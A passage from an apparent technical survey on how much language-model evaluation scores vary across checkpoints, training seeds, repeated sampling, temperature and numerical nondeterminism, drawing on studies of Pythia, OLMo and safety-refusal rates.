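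The MMLU results suggest another problem, which is that a single stray checkpoint may have inflated the standard deviation. None of the subsets of five or ten checkpoints came within 20 percent of the standard deviation across all the checkpoints, yet 83 percent of the subsets of five met the lenient condition. One stray checkpoint would produce this pattern. A subset of five has a 17 percent chance of including it, and those that do would overestimate the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.4. The other 83 percent would give estimates that are far too low, which the lenient condition accepts. The checkpoint noise of OLMo 2 7B on MMLU is also two to four times that of the other three OLMo 2 sizes. If a stray checkpoint is responsible, the close match with Madaan's seeds on MMLU is a coincidence.

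For their main experiment, Heineman and colleagues averaged the noise of the last five checkpoints over 25 models. Averaging makes the estimate much more precise, but it still leaves out the noise that the checkpoints within each run share.

### Three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports results across both seeds and checkpoints for the same recipe. For each seed, the researchers trained one model with preliminary training on artificial symbols and one without it, then averaged the scores of six checkpoints from the second half of each run.

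The models without the preliminary training averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on ten benchmarks, a range of 0.5 points. The benefit of the preliminary training varied by only 0.2 points between seeds, while its standard deviation across the checkpoints of the first seed was 0.5. (This is the standard deviation of the benefit at each step and not of the scores themselves, so most of the general improvement during training cancels out.)

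Each seed's figure is an average of six checkpoints, and averaging six independent fluctuations of 0.5 points leaves noise of about 0.2 points. The three seeds differ by no more than this remaining noise would produce, so their averages don't show that the checkpoints overstated the spread between seeds. With so few seeds, a moderate lasting difference between runs could have gone unnoticed.

On a test of repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, the checkpoints made the gain from preliminary training look more stable than it was. With the first seed, the preliminary training lowered the loss by 0.073, and the standard deviation across checkpoints was 0.024. The researchers call a gain stable if it exceeds this standard deviation, and this one was three times as large. But the preliminary training raised the loss by 0.014 with the second seed and lowered it by 0.040 with the third.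 The standard deviation across seeds was 0.044, nearly twice the first seed's checkpoint figure, even though averaging had removed some of the noise within each run.

Checkpoints were a better guide to the grammar test, where the effect of preliminary training changed sign between seeds. The researchers compared the effect at the last checkpoint with the average effect over six checkpoints, for 12 combinations of model size and training text. On the grammar test, the two had opposite signs in six combinations. One model gained 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but lost an average of 0.3 across the six checkpoints. On the ten-benchmark average, the signs always agreed. A researcher with one seed could therefore have seen from the checkpoints that the grammar results were unreliable.

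### Rerunning only the end of training

A compromise between comparing checkpoints and rerunning everything is to repeat only the end of training from a late checkpoint. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* to estimate the noise in their results. Their method places a document's web address before its text during most of pretraining. They had the resources for only one run per experiment, so they took an ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90 percent trained and finished its training three times, using different text each time.

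The three versions averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 on ten benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Individual benchmarks varied more, by up to 0.9 points. The two extra versions together needed about a fifth of the compute of a full run. The web-address method had raised the average by 1.0 point, which looks large compared with that standard deviation.

That comparison is too favourable to the method. The three versions share their starting weights and the first 90 percent of their training, so they can't show how much the result depends on either. The model with web addresses was trained differently from the beginning, so judging whether it was better by chance requires knowing the spread between complete runs. Yang and Park found that luck in their small city models was often largely settled well before pretraining finished, and late branches would all share it.

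The small spread can be misleading, as it is on OpenBookQA, an elementary science test. The three versions scored 46.0, 46.2 and 45.8, a standard deviation of 0.2. The model trained with web addresses scored 51.2, which would be 26 standard deviations above the ordinary one. But the last six published checkpoints of the ordinary run ranged from 44.2 to 48.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The three seeds of the three-billion-parameter model, without preliminary training, had a standard deviation of 1.0 on the same test, even after averaging over checkpoints. Compared with these larger spreads, the 5.2-point gain is still large but far less extraordinary.

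How much two branches of a run differ depends on the checkpoint where they start. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model at different checkpoints, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same data. After a change at step 2,000 of 5,000, the copies soon gave different answers to 28 of 200 PIQA questions, though their accuracy was the same. After a change at step 4,000, no answers differed. When they repeated the experiment with two more seeds, the checkpoint they identified as sensitive always came between steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the one they identified as stable between steps 4,000 and 5,000.

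Gao's branches used different text, which disturbs training much more than a tiny change to the weights. In Liu's experiments, changing the data order pushed the two copies' training steps almost three times as far apart, on average, as a small change to the weights did. Late branches can therefore show how much the last part of the data matters, but they probably miss differences that develop only if the runs separate earlier. Branching halfway would reveal more of these differences, and each branch would take half the compute of a complete run.

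### Averaging checkpoints

Researchers also use checkpoints to reduce noise. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's last few checkpoints, which raised the share of training data comparisons that small models predicted correctly from 68.9 to 71.3 percent on the 30-benchmark average. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, averaged the weights instead, merging several recent checkpoints into one model that they used only for evaluation. Merging five checkpoints made the scores of a one-billion-parameter model rise more steadily during training, and the average rank correlation between score and training step on four tasks increased from 0.64 to 0.79.

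Wang and colleagues calculate that merging N checkpoints divides the variance of the noise in the weights by N if the noise in neighbouring checkpoints is roughly independent. Neither kind of averaging can remove what a run's checkpoints all share, so a smooth training curve can still come from an unusually lucky run.

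## PolyPythias: fifty runs and what one run's checkpoints miss

As with the BERTs, two runs can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Heineman and colleagues compared checkpoints with reruns by their scores, so their results don't show how often this happens. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers. They pretrained each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times. With the original runs, that made ten seeds at each size and fifty runs in all.

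Every run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens. The researchers published 154 checkpoints per run, including about 7,000 new ones in total. The training program shuffled the documents before cutting them into passages of equal length, so runs with different seeds trained on different passages from the same documents.

Models of the same size had similar accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests whatever their seed, except for two runs at 410 million parameters. The runs also learned in similar phases, and accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 at every size. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language-model pretraining is largely stable. But on four of the eight tests, even the largest models scored no better than chance, so those tests were unlikely to reveal differences in ability. The eight larger runs in *Physics of Language Models* varied much more on benchmarks,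 so the conclusion may not hold for other training recipes.

### Agreement on individual answers

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that match by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if they chose independently, given how often each picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

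Suppose two models answer 200 questions with four options each, and both pick every option equally often. By chance they would agree on 25 percent. If they agree on 125 questions, or 62.5 percent, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, which is 0.5. The two models could still have the same score despite giving different answers to the other 75 questions. For example, if both were right on 75 questions, only the first on 25 and only the second on another 25, each would answer 100 correctly.

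They calculated kappa in two ways, between runs with different seeds and between each run's checkpoints and its own final answers. These are the approximate values they give for ARC Easy and SciQ, two science tests:

| Stage of training | Agreement between seeds | Agreement with the run's own final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 10,000 to the end | stays at 0.5 | keeps rising, to 1 at the last step |

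The last value is 1 because it compares the final checkpoint with itself. But the rise begins long before that, as each run's answers stabilize, while agreement between runs doesn't improve. Late checkpoints of one run therefore understate how many answers would differ in another run, even when the average scores match.

A checkpoint from step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, agrees with the finished model about as well as a separate finished run does. But the checkpoint disagrees partly because it has learned less, so its disagreements don't show which answers a fully trained rerun would change.

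The high agreement between seeds at step 1,000 is probably misleading too. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start by choosing the same wrong answers.

Answers vary between runs much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) used eight of the 410-million-parameter seeds to measure how much correctness on each question varied between runs. The median standard deviation was 0.26 on HellaSwag, where models choose sentence endings, and 0.07 on MMLU's exam questions. Part of the gap arises because these models are close to guessing on MMLU, but HellaSwag still had about three times as much variation after an adjustment for accuracy.

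Yet HellaSwag had the steadiest average score of the nine benchmarks in both Madaan's reruns and Heineman's checkpoints. Its creators chose wrong endings that weak models often mistake for right ones, so a model often assigns nearly equal probability to the right ending and the most likely wrong one. A small change in the weights can then reverse the model's choice, but these reversals nearly cancel out in the average score, as they did for BERT on MNLI. A benchmark chosen for its low checkpoint noise may therefore have a stable average but many unstable answers.

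### How far apart the runs are

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, since a model's probabilities can change a lot without changing its choice. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that Pythia models assign to 10,000 passages of text. It measures the difference between two models by KL divergence, the number of extra bits per byte needed to encode one model's text using the other model's predictions.

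For the 410-million-parameter model, the divergence between the checkpoints at steps 100,000 and 101,000 was 0.023. The divergence between finished models with different seeds averaged 0.11, nearly five times as much. The divergence between this model and the next larger Pythia was 0.28.

These figures give a rough value for ρ, the correlation between late checkpoints of one run that determines how far checkpoint noise falls short. KL divergence behaves approximately like a squared distance. If V is the variance between runs, the squared distance between two runs averages 2V and the squared distance between two checkpoints of one run averages 2V(1 − ρ), so

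$$1-\rho \approx \frac{0.023}{0.11} \approx 0.21, \qquad \sqrt{1-\rho} \approx 0.46$$

Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would therefore show a little under half of the true standard deviation in text predictions. Spacing them further apart helps little. Kishino and colleagues found that between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the divergence grew roughly as the spacing raised to the power 0.15, so ten times the spacing increased it by a factor of only 1.4. If the same was true at step 100,000, checkpoints 10,000 steps apart would show about 54 percent of the true standard deviation. The percentages could be quite different for benchmark scores.

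Differences between seeds also change during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured KL divergence between five of the ten seeds at each size. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, while they were starting to use context, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

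Runs of the larger models grew more alike again after diverging, which suggests that reruns of still larger models might differ less on ordinary text, but extrapolating from 410 million parameters isn't safe. The runs agreed well on common words and function words such as "the", but much less on rare words, nouns and verbs, which carry most of the content of an answer.

### Why one run's checkpoints resemble each other

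The usual explanation comes from *Deep Ensembles*, a study of why averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks works so well. The researchers trained image classifiers to recognise ten kinds of object, then showed them photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. They measured how widely the predictions of five networks spread around their average. The spread was 0.384 for five independent runs, 0.153 for five points along one run, and 0.155 for networks made by randomly changing the weights of a finished one.

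If we picture training as a walk downhill, each run descends into one region and stays there. Its weights keep moving, sometimes a long way, but its predictions change little. Runs with different starting weights reach different regions, where the loss is about equally low but the predictions differ. The researchers also found a winding path of low loss between regions, along which accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed.

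They also tried to get more variety from a single run by raising the learning rate again several times so that the network could escape its current region. Snapshots from these cycles still varied less than independent runs. The gap between one run and several tended to widen with harder tasks and more powerful networks. All of this work was on image classifiers, but Kishino's measurements show a similar pattern in Pythia, whose weights kept drifting late in training while its predictions hardly changed.

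### Two bad runs in ten

The 410-million-parameter runs with seeds 3 and 4 were the exceptions to the stable averages. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and ended with unusually low accuracy on at least one of four tests.

Seed 4 did much worse than seed 3. On a scale where the ten runs average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, the eight ordinary runs are between about 0.3 and 0.5, seed 3 is at −0.6 and seed 4 is at −2.8. (These are almost certainly fitted scores from a regression that matches the actual scores almost perfectly. The published table labels them as coefficients, but there is one for each run and they add up to zero.) A developer with three of the ordinary runs would have estimated a standard deviation roughly a tenth of the real one. If one run in five goes wrong, there is a 51 percent chance that three runs will all be ordinary.

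Ten runs are too few to establish that the rate is one in five, since the 95 percent confidence interval for 2 in 10 extends from 2.5 to 56 percent. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, so if the risk is the same at every size, the estimate becomes 2 in 50, with an interval of 0.5 to 14 percent. The data are too limited to tell whether the risk varies with size, because two outliers placed at random among the fifty runs would share a size 18 percent of the time.

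A single ordinary run provides almost no information about how often runs fail. Even if 95 percent of runs failed, one in twenty would still be ordinary. To rule out a failure rate of 10 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need 29 runs without a failure. Checkpoints from one ordinary run can't replace those runs, because they all come from a run in which nothing went wrong. The original 410-million-parameter Pythia was an ordinary run, and its published checkpoints gave users no reason to expect that two of the next nine runs would fail.

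Loss spikes are easy to see, and a developer can discard the run or restart it from an earlier checkpoint. But if developers don't report the runs they discard, the published results make the recipe look more reliable than it is. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting how many runs failed or were left out, since the failure rate is itself a result. Kishino and colleagues reported leaving out seeds 3 and 4, which were much further from the other seeds, so the divergence of 0.11 they report describes only ordinary runs.

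### Warning signs within a run

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs of trouble in the weights. For every checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average size and variance of the weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states. The resulting sequence of states is a training map.

Ordinary runs passed through five states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to the first. Their maps looked abnormal long before their test scores fell.

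This has limited use as a warning. When the researchers tried to predict final accuracy from only part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable result, and by then a developer has used 84 percent of the compute. The method also compares each run's statistics with those of other runs of the same size, which a developer with only one run doesn't have.

Maps based on models of 31, 70 and 160 million parameters predicted the accuracy of the 410-million-parameter runs with an R² of at least 0.96. This suggests that a developer could learn the warning signs of a failing run from smaller runs. However, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variance in accuracy among the 410-million-parameter runs, so the high R² could come mainly from separating one very bad run from the rest. Among the 160-million-parameter runs, none of which failed, the maps explained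 only 3 percent of the variance in accuracy.

### Abilities that some runs have and others lack

Sometimes runs fall into two separate groups, rather than one typical group with a few failures. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that could add the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly failed.

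They found an even sharper split when they trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules equally well, one based on grammatical structure and one based only on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, a model scores 100 percent if it has learned the structural rule and 0 if it has learned the word-order rule. With one mixture of training sentences, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0, while the three-layer models clustered around 70 percent.

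These situations can have the same average. If seven runs in ten scored 100 and the rest scored 0, the mean would also be 70, although no run would score near 70. The standard deviation of 46 points would show that the runs differ, but not that there are only two outcomes.

Checkpoint noise would be even more misleading. Once a run has settled on one rule, its late checkpoints all score close to 100 or all close to 0, so they hardly vary and ρ in the formula is close to 1. A researcher who ranked tests by checkpoint noise would place this one among the least noisy, although it is among the noisiest across runs. Heineman and colleagues found a strong correlation between checkpoint noise and seed noise on ordinary benchmarks, but that does not rule out such a case.

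Reruns reveal a split like this quickly if both outcomes are common. If seven in ten runs have one outcome and three in ten have the other, three runs have a 63 percent chance of including both.

To look for clusters in a larger model without repeating its pretraining, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the training text, some models scored near 0 because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers, while others scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so they weren't an artifact of the scoring method. The split wasn't visible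 in the distribution of overall training loss, which had a single smooth peak.

All 80 models inherited most of their weights from one pretraining run, so the experiment can't show how often complete reruns would split. It does show that randomness in a small part of the network can be enough to cause a split. With more than 20 percent MMLU, all the models gave valid answers, as did a larger Qwen model with 10 percent. Clusters seem most likely when a recipe provides barely enough data or capacity to teach an ability. A developer who trains one model at each size may then see an ability appear suddenly, even though the chance of learning it has been rising gradually.

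### Gender bias or an unreliable test

Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, and here the scores varied widely between seeds. In one test, models completed simple sentences with words such as "man" or "woman", and a strong preference for male words appeared suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000. In another, CrowS-Pairs, models chose between stereotyped and unstereotyped versions of a sentence.

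The researchers think the spread is more likely to come from unreliable tests, which are short or contain poor questions, than from real differences in bias between runs. Suppose a test has 100 sentence pairs and every model assigns nearly equal probability to the two versions in each pair. If small differences in the weights determine which version a model favors, independently for each pair, the scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, even though no run has a stronger overall tendency than another.

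One way to check whether the runs differ in bias is to split the test in half. If the runs that look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other, they probably do differ. Another is to compare late checkpoints of the same run. If their scores vary as much as scores do between runs, the test is the likelier cause of the variation. Scores that are steady within each run but different between runs are better evidence of a real difference, although they could still depend on the particular sentences in the test.

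## Repeated sampling from one fixed model

Anyone who can query a model can sample it repeatedly, without retraining it or having its weights. The results are easy to misread because "error bar" can refer to several kinds of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) separates these kinds and measures them on millions of graded answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments.

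### Prediction noise and data noise

Prediction noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another set from the same source might be easier. Total noise combines the two.

Suppose a model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p̄ over N questions. If we draw a question at random and sample one answer, it is right with probability p̄, and the variance of a right-or-wrong result is p̄(1 − p̄). This splits into two parts, by the same law that gave the formula for pretraining seeds, fine-tuning seeds and samples:

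$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first part is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. The first equals the average of pᵢ² minus p̄², and the second equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ², so they sum to p̄ − p̄².

On a 600-question test, a model that gets half the questions right 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time averages 60 percent. The total variance is 0.24, made up of 0.09 from the questions and 0.15 from sampling. Dividing by 600 and taking square roots gives standard errors of 2.0 points in total, 1.2 from the questions and 1.6 from sampling.

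Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already set out this decomposition and showed what happens when a researcher averages K answers to each question:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right)$$

With ten answers per question, the standard error in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.3 points. More answers per question can't reduce it below 1.2 points, so going lower would require more questions.

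Neither part, as measured, includes variation from the training seed. Wang lists training seeds as a possible source of prediction noise, but measures that noise by resampling answers from finished models. Low prediction noise in these results therefore doesn't mean that a retrained model would score about the same.

### Comparing models in pairs

When two models answer the same questions, a researcher can subtract their scores question by question. The variance of the difference is

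$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and much of the data noise cancels. The prediction noise doesn't cancel, because the two models' outputs are sampled independently.

Wang applied this to every pair of models on each benchmark and calls it the all-pairs paired method. Earlier leaderboards compared every model with one reference model, which can give misleading error bars for two models that resemble each other but not the reference. Wang left out pairs whose scores were more than five standard errors apart, since it is already clear which of those models is better.

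The total noise was predictable. For two models with accuracy near p, the variance of the difference between their scores on one question is roughly p(1 − p), about the same as for one model alone. A simple theory gives this result. Suppose both models have the same chance u of getting a given question right, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, so that it is close to 0 or 1 for most of them. The data noise then cancels completely, and the prediction variance, 2u(1 − u), averages exactly p(1 − p).

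Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from data was typically less than half the standard error from prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the standard error from data was about a sixth of the standard error from prediction for two models trained from the same checkpoint.

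Averaging can therefore make comparisons much more sensitive. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the standard error of the difference is 6 points if a researcher samples one answer per problem and ignores that both models answered the same problems. Accounting for this pairing reduces it to 4 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to 1 or 2. The smallest statistically significant difference falls from 12 points to between 2 and 4.

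Simple estimates of the data noise are too high when each question has only a few answers, for the same reason that Zhong and colleagues' uncorrected estimates of pretraining variance were. With five answers per MATH500 problem, Wang's uncorrected estimates of the paired data variance were off by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

Models that did little better than guessing on MMLU were an exception to the general pattern, because their noise was closer to that of two unrelated models. Two software agents were also outliers because they chose between candidate answers with a deterministic filter. All the measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear whether refusals or biases follow the same pattern.

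A more sensitive comparison of two models can still mislead someone who wants to compare the recipes used to train them. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run. That is strong evidence that one run's models were better at such tasks, but with only one run per recipe, it doesn't show that the same recipe would win if both were rerun. Two runs of the same recipe usually differ slightly too, and with enough samples that difference would also become statistically significant.

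### A behaviour found in 5 percent of answers

The same problem arises when an evaluator measures how often a model does something harmful. Suppose the behaviour appears in 500 of 10,000 independently sampled answers. The estimated rate is 5 percent, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.6 to 5.4 percent. Now suppose that the true rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between pretraining runs. The table shows how uncertain the evaluator would be about this model and about the recipe's average, in points:

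| Answers sampled | Standard error for this model | Standard error for the recipe's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 3.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 3.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 3.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

After the first thousand answers, the evaluator learns almost nothing more about the recipe from further sampling. With answers from only one model, the evaluator could fill in only the middle column.

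The invented figure of 3 points is close to one measured by Chang and colleagues. They sampled 20 answers from each of 150 safety-trained models to about 3,200 prompts designed to get past refusals. With more than 64,000 answers per model, sampling error in a model's overall rate of non-refusal is at most 0.2 points. But one model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of the average for its training data, which includes chance variation from both pretraining and later training. Using three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points.

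The standard error of 0.22 points also assumes that the 10,000 answers are independent. Suppose they are 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the behaviour appears in half the answers to ten of the prompts and never in the rest. The overall rate is still 5 percent. The standard error is 0.16 points when estimating the rate for these 100 prompts, but about 1.5 points when estimating it for prompts of this kind in general, because only ten prompts produced the behaviour. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent, and found a similar problem with related questions. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

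### Behaviours that never appear

If the behaviour never appears, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly suggest that it can't happen. Statisticians instead ask how common it could be and still have a 5 percent chance of going unseen in n independent answers:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the behaviour appears in none of 300 answers, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on its rate of about 1 percent, or 10,000 occurrences in a million answers.

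The bound applies only to this model, with the same sampling settings and the same mix of prompts. If all 300 answers are to one prompt, it covers only that prompt. It does not extend to other pretraining runs, because all 300 answers come from one run.

The bound can also stop applying once someone trains the model further. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that one base model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 tries, even when the question was in Greek, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of Greek reasoning. After fine-tuning, about 98 percent of the model's reasoning was in Greek.

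### What temperature changes

How much a model's answers vary depends partly on a setting called the temperature. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{word } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature favours the most likely words more strongly. If two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at temperature 1, they have 69 and 31 percent at 0.5, and 88 and 12 percent at 0.2. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely word.

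Lowering the temperature reduces prediction noise, but it can increase data noise by the same amount. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across questions. At temperature 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the prediction variance is zero and the data variance is 1/4, which leaves the total unchanged. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, with about the same total.

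Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In another of Miller's examples, accuracy rises from 67 to 75 percent when the temperature falls from 1 to 0. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will perform for its users should therefore sample it at the temperature they will use.

Temperature also affects how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between repeats for 13 to 24 percent of the requests at temperature 1, depending on the model, and for 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0.

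Most of the unstable requests were borderline. In a closer look at one model, Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89 percent of requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, but none of those about self-harm were.

### Consistent answers that another run would change

A model can give the same answer every time even though another pretraining run would have given a different one. Suppose one run gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent and another gives it 45 percent. At temperature 0, the first model always outputs "yes" and the second always outputs "no", so repeated sampling would find no variation in either. At temperature 1, each model's samples would split almost evenly, which would at least show that the answer was close.

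But if the first run gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent and the second gives it 1 percent, sampling at temperature 1 gives no such hint. Zhao and colleagues' small transformers come close to this case, because many runs settled firmly on either the grammatical rule or the word-order rule.

Chang and colleagues found less extreme differences in their safety-trained models. They selected the prompts that a model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. When they repeated only the later training, the new model also failed that often on 75.0 percent of those prompts, compared with 60.9 percent for a model from another pretraining run.

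After correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers to each prompt, non-refusal rates across all the prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 between models from different runs with the same data. More sampling could not remove that difference, because the correction had already removed the sampling noise.

### Sampling spread and training spread

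Several studies report both how much scores vary between training runs and another kind of error bar. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compare training variation with the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions. Two others resampled answers from fixed models. One is *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), in which Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov trained models to learn from their own majority answers. The other, *Projected Distillation* (2026), describes training an eight-billion-parameter model on minimally corrected versions of its own wrong answers.

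The table gives the results of all four studies in the same form, as one standard deviation in points. Each study varied only the fine-tuning seed.

| Study and test | Between training runs | Other source of uncertainty | Its size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Greek reasoning | 4.4 | Choice of questions | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, text overlap | 0.6 to 1.0 | Choice of questions | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
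| Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC mathematics | 0.4 | New answers, 32 per question | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, AIME mathematics | 1.7 | New answers, 32 per question | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| *Projected Distillation*, MATH-500 | 23.7 | New answers, one per question | 0.5 | about 45 |

The Greek study describes training variation as roughly twice the usual error bar of 3.4 points. That error bar shows how much the score might change with a different set of 1,000 questions. The researchers used greedy decoding and never resampled the answers, so they compared training variation with data noise but did not measure prediction noise.

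"Twice" also seems to come from comparing unlike quantities, the full range of three training runs (7.7 points) and a margin of error (3.4 points). If the margin is a 95 percent margin, as such figures usually are, one standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across training runs is 2.5 times that. With only three runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the training standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 16.

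Gkountouras and colleagues describe training and sampling variation as being of the same order, but the two are similar partly because each score averages 32 answers per question. With one answer per question, the sampling standard deviation would be √32, or about 5.7, times as large, which is about 7 points on AIME, a test with only 30 problems. Training variation would stay at about 1.2 points, after subtracting the sampling noise that the scores of separate training runs also contain. With thousands of answers per question, sampling variation would be much smaller than training variation.

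Their training was also very short, only about a dozen steps on the 83 AMC problems, so runs had little opportunity to diverge. The Greek models trained on tens of thousands of examples.

*Projected Distillation* describes training variation as about fifty times sampling variation. The ratio is large because its three training seeds scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 percent. Fifty is probably too high, because the sampling figure in the table rests on three rounds of answers from one model. Pooled over the seven models the researchers resampled on this test, the sampling standard deviation is about 1.6 points, which gives a ratio of about 15. Training variation can also be very different on two similar tests. On another 500 problems from the same collection, scores from three training seeds of the same method had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

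*The FID Lottery* (2026) gives a steadier figure from a larger experiment with image generators, which used 25 training seeds and ten sets of images from each model. The score for how closely generated images resemble real ones varied 3.2 times as much between training runs as between sets of images from the same model. This figure doesn't apply to language models, which are too different from image generators.

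None of these ratios could serve as a general correction factor, because they depend on the test, the length of training and the number of answers, and because none of the studies in the table repeated the pretraining.

### When temperature zero still varies

A fixed model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where in principle the answer should always be the same. This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. If two words have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on the new choice.

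Servers process several people's prompts together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast programs the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. The same prompt can therefore get different text depending on the other requests in its batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, since the variation doesn't come from a random number generator.

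These tiny differences can greatly affect models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 points. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

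*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly changes word probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affects those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Like ordinary sampling, rounding can therefore reveal where this model gives several answers similar probabilities, but probably not where it strongly favors one answer that another training run would change.

The repeatability of greedy decoding differs between setups. The Greek researchers regenerated 5,156 greedy answers and got exactly the same text each time, while repeated greedy tests in *Projected Distillation* gave slightly different scores. In Larsen's experiment, the model that did the labelling caused some of the label changes at temperature 0, including at least nine of the 81 changes for one of the four models.

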